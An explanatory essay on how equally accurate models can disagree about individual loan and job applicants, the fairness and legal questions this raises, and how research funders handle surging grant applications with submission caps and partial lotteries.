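They tested the measures on criminal justice records, not on loans. In one dataset of 5,380 defendants, the best linear model was wrong about rearrest for 33% of people. With a tolerance of one percentage point, switching to a single competing model changed 17% of the predictions, and ambiguity was 44%. The bound allowed a discrepancy of 66%, far above the observed 17%, so the models shared many mistakes. Across eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

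These figures came from an exhaustive search. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 ordinary models on the first dataset by varying some common settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10%. A developer who tries a few versions and sees little disagreement therefore can't conclude that equally accurate models rarely disagree.

### Two sets of credit applications

In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two credit datasets, one with about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit and the other with 1,000 applicants to a German bank. They scored models by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. They first chose the best of at least 600 candidates as a reference model, as a developer with no stake in any applicant might. Then they trained a much larger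 pool and kept every model whose score was within a set percentage of the reference model's. For example, if the reference model scored 0.200 and the tolerance was 1%, they would keep models that scored up to 0.202.

The table gives the share of test applicants for whom at least one of the kept models reversed the reference decision.

| Tolerance | Home equity: models kept | Home equity: decisions reversible | German bank: models kept | German bank: decisions reversible |
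|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0% | 12 | 41.5% |
| 1% | 56 | 12.8% | 26 | 48.5% |
| 5% | 1,972 | 61.9% | 294 | 68.5% |

The zero in the first row means only that the search found no other model that close to the reference. The German figures are probably high partly because the dataset is small. The researchers compared models on 200 applicants, which is too few to reliably tell good models apart.

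Counting reversed decisions can also miss large differences in risk estimates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes two models that make identical yes-or-no predictions, though one estimates a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A lender that sets interest rates by risk would offer that person very different terms depending on which model it used.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a tool that has been in use for more than 15 years and found that many similarly accurate models need not disagree severely about individuals. Giving each inmate the lowest risk that any model assigned was an effective way to handle the remaining disagreement. That rule would be hard to copy in lending. In the ten-model example, approving everyone whom any model approves would mean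 approving all 1,000 applicants, including those who will default, because for each defaulter one model wrongly predicts repayment. An employer with ten openings couldn't use the rule either, since it couldn't hire every applicant whom some model favors.

All these figures describe models' predictions, which a loan officer or recruiter may overrule. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that earlier research generally didn't test whether differences between models affect people's decisions.

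### A fairer model and an unexplained refusal

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that a firm with many equally accurate models can choose one that is fairer, more robust or easier to explain without losing accuracy. But they also warn that the firm then can't cite accuracy to explain to a rejected applicant why it used the model that rejected them.

Suppose 500 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans, and 400 in each group would repay. Two models correctly refuse everyone who would default, but each also wrongly refuses 100 people who would repay. The first model wrongly refuses 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, so it approves 66% of A and 74% of B. The second wrongly refuses 50 from each group, so it approves 70% of both. Both models are 90% accurate, and a developer who compares only accuracy could easily deploy the first without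 noticing the gap in approval rates.

Switching to the second model means refusing at least 20 more people in the second group who would have repaid. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whose work Black and colleagues discuss, argues that these people have no claim to the first model, because no one is entitled to one equally accurate model over another. Black and colleagues add that, by the same reasoning, accuracy doesn't require refusing any particular person.

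They call a selection arbitrary if it was made without thought, perhaps by someone who didn't know there was a choice. A deliberate random draw isn't arbitrary in this sense. Their remedy is a written "meta-rule" that states in advance what an acceptable model must do and why. A lender's rule might require a model to reach 95% accuracy, use only recent banking activity, and have nearly equal rates of correct approval across groups. The lender would also record how much time and money it had for the search.

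Several models will usually satisfy the rule. Marx and colleagues searched for models close to the best on both accuracy and a fairness measure, and found 102. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite. Better technology won't necessarily reduce it, since complex models can be both more accurate and more sensitive to chance differences in training.

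For the models that remain, Black and colleagues suggest a majority vote where consistency matters most, as in government. The vote would be right about everyone in the ten-model example, but real models share too many mistakes for that. For private lenders and employers, they suggest that each pick its own model at random, so that an applicant rejected by one firm has a chance at the next. A lender with a documented rule can give the applicant a better answer than "this model was accurate," but it still can't explain why it didn't use one of the other models that satisfied the rule.

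### Less discriminatory alternatives

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful unless it serves a legitimate need. Even then, the firm may be liable if there is a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that meets the same need with a smaller disparity. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that multiplicity makes such alternatives almost always available, so firms in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for them.

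In a basic search, the developer trains many models, discards those that fall too far below the best accuracy, and compares the gap in approval rates between groups for each remaining model. Like the top score among many samples, the smallest measured gap probably looks better than it really is, so the developer should measure it again on new applicants.

How far a search can narrow the gap in approval rates depends partly on the data. Suppose 400 of 500 people in one group would repay and 350 of 500 in the other. A perfectly accurate model would approve 400 people in the first group and 350 in the second. Each mistake changes one group's approvals by one, so equal approval rates require at least 50 mistakes among the 1,000 applicants. No model that is more than 95% accurate can therefore have equal rates. A model that is 90% accurate may have them, but the mistakes that close the gap would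 mean rejecting individuals who would repay or approving individuals who would not.

Someone also has to decide how much accuracy a firm must give up, how large an improvement counts, and when the firm may stop looking. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, conclude that no purely quantitative definition will work and that the law needs a standard of "reasonableness." They identify mathematical and computational obstacles to an efficient search but give evidence that these are weak in a formal sense, so the difficulty of searching doesn't seem to excuse a firm from trying.

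### The law in December 2026

Lenders now face much less legal pressure to search. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and its main regulation had recognized disparate-impact claims under an "effects test" since 1977. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes most of the rules under the Act, removed the test. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that ECOA doesn't authorize disparate-impact liability, because its text prohibits discrimination without referring to the effects of a practice. The agency also worried that lenders might try to avoid liability by considering race or sex when designing their policies. Opponents pointed to the Act's history, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices.

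Advocacy groups and companies sued in May over the CFPB's revised ECOA rule. Some of the plaintiffs offer services that help lenders detect and reduce bias in their models (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026), so they also have a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, and it took effect on July 21, according to a later Consumer Finance Monitor update (2026). The last brief is due on January 12, 2027. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA permits claims over unintentional discrimination. For now, the rule still prohibits intentional discrimination, but it doesn't make a lender liable merely for overlooking a less discriminatory model.

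Employers are in a different position because, as the CFPB itself notes, the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. A 2025 executive order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." The order doesn't overturn those rulings, but federal agencies will probably give rejected job applicants less help in relying on them.

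### When is an arbitrary refusal a wrong?

Discrimination law protects particular groups, so it doesn't help someone who belongs to no disadvantaged group and loses a loan because a developer happened to keep one model and delete another. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argue that a single refusal of this kind usually doesn't wrong the applicant. The applicant can't complain that the lender had no rule, because software follows rules. They could more plausibly complain that the rule serves the lender's own aims badly, perhaps because it relies on an accidental pattern in old data. But that assumes the lender owes it to the applicant to make money more efficiently, and it is hard to see why the lender would. Creel and Hellman make exceptions, for instance where an employer rejects someone because of race, or announces its criteria and then ignores them.

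Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when many institutions repeat it. Suppose each of ten lenders wrongly refuses 10% of the same 1,000 creditworthy applicants, for 1,000 wrong refusals in total. If the lenders share a model, the same 100 people receive all of these refusals and can't borrow anywhere. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, about 650 people receive at least one refusal, but the chance that anyone is refused by all ten is about one in ten million. Shutting a person out of borrowing or employment altogether requires a justification, they argue, and an arbitrary rule has none. They add that separate firms may exclude the same people even with different software if they train it on the same data. They suggest that a firm keep several good models and pick one at random for each decision.

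Black and colleagues object that US credit laws guard against arbitrary decisions whether or not the applicant can go elsewhere. Lenders must tell people the main reasons for a refusal, for example, even in a market with many lenders. Creel and Hellman instead explain such requirements by noting that stated reasons can expose illegal motives, reveal errors in someone's file and help them do better next time. In their view, none of this implies a general right to a non-arbitrary decision.

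The two complaints are also in tension, because variety among lenders can itself look arbitrary. Black and colleagues discuss a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took this as evidence of arbitrary assessment. The bureaus may have held different records, which would explain some of the gap. But any part of it that came from different models is the kind of variety that gives a rejected applicant another chance.

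Creel and Hellman seem right that most of the harm comes from repetition, but they overlook a more modest complaint. A lender can find out fairly cheaply whether the models that pass its own checks give an applicant different predictions, and it could look at those applications again before refusing them. Marx and colleagues think such applicants should be able to contest their predictions. In the home-equity data, at a tolerance of 1%, they would number at most 243 of 1,899, which seems manageable. In the German data, they would be nearly half of all applicants, and the lender might do better to ask whether its model is good enough to use.

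### Choosing the model that looks best in an audit

A firm choosing among equally accurate models can pick a fairer one or one that only looks fair. New York City requires audits of hiring tools to report an impact ratio, the selection rate of the least-favored group divided by that of the most-favored group. Federal guidelines use four-fifths as a benchmark for this ratio.

Suppose a developer has 100 models, each of which would in the long run select 60% of one group and 80% of the other, a ratio of 0.75. In a test on 200 people from each group, any one model has about one chance in six of scoring above 0.80 by luck. If the models' errors were independent, the best of the 100 would score nearly 0.9. Models tested on the same people share some of their errors, so the best score would be lower, but the developer would still have a good chance of finding a model that appears to meet the 0.80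 benchmark.

A test on new applicants would expose this kind of luck, but other choices are harder to detect. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research in which one model's fairness scores varied widely with design and evaluation choices. A developer could therefore choose the definition of a group, or the way of handling missing data, that gives the best score.

Chou and colleagues examined which kinds of disclosure would reveal manipulation. They distinguish cherry-picking, in which the developer trains many defensible models and keeps the most convenient one, from directly altering a finished model. They assume that developers will describe their work vaguely but won't risk the penalties for outright lies. Each row of the table adds to what the auditor receives in the row above.

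| What the auditor receives | Altered model | Cherry-picked model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | undetected | undetected |
| Freedom to test the model with new inputs | undetected | undetected |
| Training data and code | detected | undetected |
| A search plan registered in advance | detected | detected |

An auditor with full access to the data and code still cannot detect cherry-picking from them, because the chosen model really was trained that way. Rerunning the training produces the same model and reveals nothing about the ones the developer discarded.

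Requiring several measures at once reduces the room for manipulation but doesn't eliminate it. Chou and colleagues added checks on calibration, on how well the model ranks people, and on the impact ratio. At a tolerance of 1%, these checks reduced the share of reversible decisions from 12.8% to 9.3% in the home-equity data and from 48.5% to 35.0% in the German data.

The study also tested Reconcile, a procedure for settling disagreements between two models. It finds the people on whom the models disagree, compares both predictions with what happened, corrects the model that was further off, and repeats. When the second model was chosen to reverse the reference decision for a particular applicant, the reversal survived for 6.5% of home-equity applicants, compared with 1.07% when the second model was random. In the German data the figures were 41.85% and 19.88%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates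 the advantage of choosing the model deliberately, because a random model often agrees with the reference decision from the start, leaving no reversal to survive.

Current rules seldom require the disclosure that would help most. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in fields from insurance to hiring. The rules in every field require some documentation, and in most fields a regulator or court can demand data or code. None of the fields requires developers to register a search plan in advance. The researchers recommend such plans for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in a trial, where registration takes little effort. Lenders and employers update their models too often for this to work well, so the researchers suggest that these firms keep dated versions. A regulator could then judge a disputed refusal by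 the model that produced it, rather than by a more convenient one trained after the complaint.

Dated versions don't show how the firm originally chose the model. If a firm registers a plan, the plan has to state which models the firm will try and the rule for picking the final one. A list of 2,000 configurations with no such rule would leave the firm free to choose whichever result it liked.

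## Research proposals when more pass than can be funded

A research funder usually has experts score each proposal, rejects those below a minimum score to keep out weak work, and funds the rest from the top down until the money runs out. If ten times as many proposals pass as the budget can cover, small differences in score decide which ones get funded.

The EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships receive far more passing proposals than they can fund. The European Commission's *MSCA awards €404.3 million to postdoctoral researchers* (2026) reports that reviewers evaluated 16,836 applications and the Commission funded 1,610. Only 5% fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). So about 16,000 proposals passed, and one in ten won funding. The threshold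 is 70%, but an applicant quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships* scored 90.7% and was not funded. Even if a stricter threshold had excluded 20%, the share that failed in 2018, nearly 13,500 proposals would still have competed for 1,610 fellowships.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) collected figures from 12 funders in six countries. Its *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose 17% between 2022 and 2024 and 57% between 2022 and 2025. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for Marie Curie postdoctoral fellowships. Geraint Rees, who wrote the analysis with RoRI's director James Wilsdon, argues that AI agents reduce the work of producing another application to zero (Times Higher Education's *New AI agents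 pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*).

Rees and Wilsdon think AI played a large part but accept that nobody can yet say how large. Another likely cause of the Marie Curie figures is the EU's recruitment of researchers abroad after the US cut science funding (Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%*). Applications to the UK's central research funder have almost doubled since 2017–18, five years before ChatGPT appeared, and the success rate has fallen from 36% to 19% (Naddaf, 2025).

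Some evidence suggests that AI helps individual proposals. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) examined confidential submissions from two large US universities. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), proposals with heavy AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with little, even for the same investigators. The study found no such link at the National Science Foundation (NSF). Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports that AI use was also associated with less original ideas. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) argues that good presentation used to be a sign of serious preparation, and that reviewers still reward it even though it now takes little effort. The NIH result fits this argument, but the NSF result doesn't.

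### Limits on submissions

Since September 25, 2025, NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants. NIH (2025) explained that AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially written, but Rees and Wilsdon call bans of this kind impossible to enforce. The limit of six is easy to enforce, but NIH expected it to affect relatively few people, so it stops extreme cases without doing much about a general rise in applications.

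The preprint server arXiv publishes papers rather than funding them, and it is short of moderators' time. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced a stopgap cap on submissions from October 1, 2026. Each submitter may now send in at most two papers a month and have at most three under consideration at a time. Papers that moderators reject count toward the limit, a rule Avasthi (2026) complains about.

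In October, the first month under the cap, submissions reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions per day rose only about 1% from September, which is a day shorter, compared with average growth of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed growth slightly, but one month is not enough to tell.

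Avasthi mainly objects that the cap ties how much science people can publish to how much time volunteers have to check it. This is a fair description. Any limit on numbers reduces the reading, but it treats a researcher with five good papers the same as one with five padded ones.

### How often reviewers agree

Ranking thousands of passing proposals makes sense only if reviewers can tell which are better. In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon reported that when a second set of reviewers assessed 150 NSF proposals, half of which had been funded, the decision would have changed for about a quarter of them. Tossing a coin would have changed half, so the reviewers' judgments were not random.

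Reviewers agree much less when all the proposals are good, because most of their agreement is about which proposals are weak. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications that NIH had already funded, in panels run like NIH's own. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications.

Studies of scientists' later output found something similar. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) found that among funded NIH projects, those with scores one standard deviation worse had about 15% fewer citations. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the data for grants with scores in the best 20% and found that within that group, scores predicted productivity poorly. Both results can be true, since reviewers may see large differences in quality but miss small ones.

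### Can a model pick the better proposal?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose among proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and software filtered out weaker drafts along the way. Ten safety researchers then scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. After scoring alone, they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

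Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside their discussion pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 49% overall but 68% for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence. The researchers could therefore tell when to trust their own judgment, but they were strongly confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion.

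Baig and colleagues also classified the causes of disagreement. Misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions and ignorance of earlier work accounted for 37% of cases, and more careful reviewing could prevent many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, so they needed a rule for trading these off rather than more information.

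The final benchmark has 92 pairs. In each, one researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart with strong confidence, so these are the easy cases. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. A more direct method gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. Random guessing would put most scores between 40% and 60%. Every other model scored in or near that range, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

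Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that result comes from the same setup as the overall 60%, the model was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question, as they do in many funding calls. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to reward a proposal for fitting the question closely, but the models' explanations suggest that the models did so anyway. Hiding the question improved the models' results on the same-question pairs by 17 points. All of this is tentative because there were only 18 such pairs.

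One reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that the humans had too little time. They had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The objection seems right, and the 77% may underestimate what careful reviewers can do. But a panel with thousands of applications may not have much more time for each one.

La Caixa Foundation in Barcelona gives AI an easier task: finding proposals with little chance of winning. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* describes a round in which three algorithms flagged 122 of 714 biomedical proposals. Two human reviewers put 46 of those back. The other 638 went to specialists, who still had to choose 34 winners. The screening cut the specialists' work by about a tenth. Because the system learned from past winners, it may be biased against unusual ideas.

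### How a partial lottery works

Some funders no longer try to rank proposals that their reviewers can't separate. In a partial lottery, the funder uses the reviews to reject weak proposals, may fund a few outstanding ones, and draws lots among the rest. Nature's *When the best decision is no decision* (2026) reports that more funders are starting to use lotteries to break ties.

The British Academy began a trial in 2022 with its small research grants of up to £10,000. Reviewers decide only whether a proposal meets the quality threshold, and every proposal that does goes into the draw. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) draws lots only near the funding line. Rachel Heyard and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, give a method for deciding which proposals are near enough:

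1. Panel members score the proposals.
2. A statistical model estimates each proposal's quality, allowing for strict and generous members and for how much their scores vary.
3. The model calculates each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better. If three rivals are better with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the expected rank is 2.6.
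4. The funder orders the proposals by expected rank and draws a provisional line at the last one it can afford.
5. Each expected rank has a range of uncertainty. If the whole range is on the better side of the line, the proposal gets funded. If the whole range is on the worse side, the funder rejects it.
6. Proposals whose range includes the line enter a draw for the remaining money.

Here is an invented example in which the budget covers three of six proposals, so the line is at 3.2.

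| Proposal | Expected rank | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 1 to 2 | fund |
| B | 3.0 | 2 to 4 | draw |
| C | 3.2 | 2 to 4 | draw |
| D | 3.5 | 2 to 5 | draw |
| E | 4.4 | 4 to 5 | reject |
| F | 5.6 | 5 to 6 | reject |

An ordinary ranking would fund A, B and C. The partial lottery funds A and picks two of B, C and D at random, since the panel has no real evidence that D is worse than B or C. The model doesn't determine how wide the ranges should be. Wider ranges put more proposals into the lottery, so the funder has to decide how certain it must be to reject a proposal.

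### What happened when funders tried it

Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed the applicants, and 126 replied. Of these, 63% found a lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% didn't. For other kinds of grant, 40% found it acceptable and 37% didn't. Past winners were more favorable. Several applicants supported a lottery provided that reviewers first removed the ineligible proposals and funded the outstanding ones.

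The British Academy reported early in its trial of a funding draw that winners came from a wider range of ethnic backgrounds and institutions. A draw can have this effect because it removes reviewers' preference for familiar names, or because people who expected to lose now think it worth applying. Counting the winners from each group isn't enough to tell these causes apart. A draw also can't correct bias in reviewers' decisions about which proposals pass, because the proposals they unfairly reject never enter the draw.

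Savings for applicants are less certain. Danielle Herbert, Adrian Barnett and Nicholas Graves (2013) estimated that Australian scientists spent 550 working years on 3,727 proposals for a single round of medical research funding. In theory, a draw should reduce that time. In Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom's (2019) model of grant competitions, applicants waste less effort on their proposals when polishing them beyond the threshold gains nothing. But most of the New Zealand applicants reported spending as much time as before.

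AI is reducing the time it takes to write proposals, so most of the work now falls to reviewers. If funders draw lots after review, reviewers avoid long arguments over close cases but still have to read every proposal. Finn Luebber and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink funding by putting the lottery first*, propose drawing lots first and reviewing only the proposals drawn. The amount of reading then stays the same however many applications arrive, but an outstanding proposal can be eliminated before anyone has read it.

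### The case for drawing lots

Peter Stone's main argument for lotteries, in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), is that they keep bad reasons out of a decision. Suppose a panel has 20 grants left and 40 proposals that it considers equally good. If the members have to keep arguing, they will find some reason to prefer one, perhaps a famous university or a former student. A draw excludes such reasons, but it also excludes good ones, so Stone's argument applies only once the good reasons have run out, or when keeping out the bad ones matters more than letting in the good ones.

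Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, argue that Marie Curie fellowship scores are now so compressed near the top that the decisions already resemble a lottery, and that funders should consider holding a real one. With an open draw, an applicant rejected with a score of 90.7% would at least know that chance decided the outcome. Otherwise, they might spend months trying to correct a fault that the proposal doesn't have.

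In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson (2024) argue that when several people have a claim to something scarce, always giving it to the one with the highest score treats the other claims as worthless. A lottery gives each claim some weight, and it can give stronger claims a better chance. They add that predictions are uncertain, and that randomness can keep many institutions from all turning away the same people, as with arbitrary lending models.

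This is persuasive for housing or medical care, which exist to help the people who apply. It is weaker for research grants, because the public pays for them to get good research, and it isn't clear that a scientist with a sound proposal has a claim to the money. Stone's argument seems better for grants, but it assumes that no reasons remain for choosing one proposal over another. If the proposals are merely on a par, a funder could instead commit to a priority, such as riskier work, and choose on that basis.

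### What a draw throws away

The most serious objection to drawing at random is that scores can contain a little information about quality even when reviewers disagree a lot. Suppose 100 proposals pass, there are ten grants, and the scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with true quality. The ten highest scores average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so those proposals are on average 0.2 × 1.7, or about a third of a standard deviation, above the mean in true quality. Drawing ten at random from all 100 gives up this advantage.

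A narrower draw gives up much less. If the funder takes the top five proposals and draws the other five from the next 15, the winners' scores average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.7. The funder keeps about 92% of the advantage, whatever the correlation. That favors the Swiss design over one that gives every proposal above the threshold the same chance, at least for large grants. For £10,000 grants, the simpler draw may be worth the loss.

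A lottery can also become an excuse for poor reviewing. A funder that saw only the 53% agreement in *TASTE* might conclude that its reviewers were guessing and put every proposal into a lottery. Asking reviewers how confident they were and letting them talk to each other would have revealed some judgments that deserved to count. Before using a lottery, a funder should probably have a second group review a sample of proposals, as Cole and colleagues did, and check where the two groups stop agreeing.

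Rees and Wilsdon would rather shift assessment from the written proposal toward the researchers' record, with AI helping to build the shortlist. A record is harder to fake than a plan, but this approach tends to favor people who have already won grants, and Rees and Wilsdon themselves warn about the effect on early-career researchers.

### Gaming the threshold and the entry limits

In a lottery, applicants can raise their chances by entering more proposals. If 100 applicants enter one passing proposal each for ten grants, each has a 10% chance. If one of them enters five instead, that applicant has about a 40% chance of winning at least once. If everyone enters five and nobody may win twice, each applicant's chance is back to about 10%, and reviewers have 500 proposals to read. Holding the draw before review would make this worse, because a proposal wouldn't have to be good to be entered.

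The obvious remedy is to give each person one place in the draw, however many of their proposals pass. People could still submit extra proposals to improve their chances of passing the threshold. If reviewers' errors were independent, someone whose proposals each had a 50% chance of passing would get at least one through 98% of the time with the six applications that NIH allows. Six versions of one idea would probably meet the same objections, so the real figure would be lower. Allowing each person one application per round would remove this advantage more reliably, but someone with two good ideas could submit only one.

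Teams can get around limits on individuals. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting, because arXiv's cap applies only to the author who submits the paper. Five co-authors could together submit ten papers a month. NIH counts applications by principal investigator, so a laboratory that wanted to submit a seventh application would have to name someone else as principal investigator.

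The European Research Council planned to make some rejected applicants wait up to three years before reapplying, to discourage weak applications. More than 1,000 researchers objected that this would favor safe ideas (Times Higher Education's *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule* (2026)), and the council later reversed the plan. The objection has some force when review is noisy, because many of the applicants made to wait will have had good proposals that were rejected by chance.

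Passing the threshold also helps weak applicants more under a lottery than under a ranking. Suppose 100 good proposals pass, and AI polish lifts 100 poor ones just over the threshold too. In a lottery for ten grants, about five go to poor proposals, and each good applicant's chance falls from 10% to 5%. A ranking would still give the good proposals some advantage, provided the scores reflected anything besides polish. A funder that adopts a lottery therefore has to put more of its reviewing effort into the threshold and check for things that are hard to generate, such as preliminary results or a convincing answer in an interview.

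Reviewers can game the process as well. In the Swiss design, a proposal with a high enough score skips the draw and is certain to be funded, so a reviewer with a favorite has a reason to exaggerate. The statistical model corrects for members who score everyone generously, but not for a member who inflates a single score. The staff who run the draw could also repeat it until they like the result. Publishing the list of entries beforehand and drawing in front of witnesses, as US purchasing rules require for tied bids, prevents that with almost no effort.
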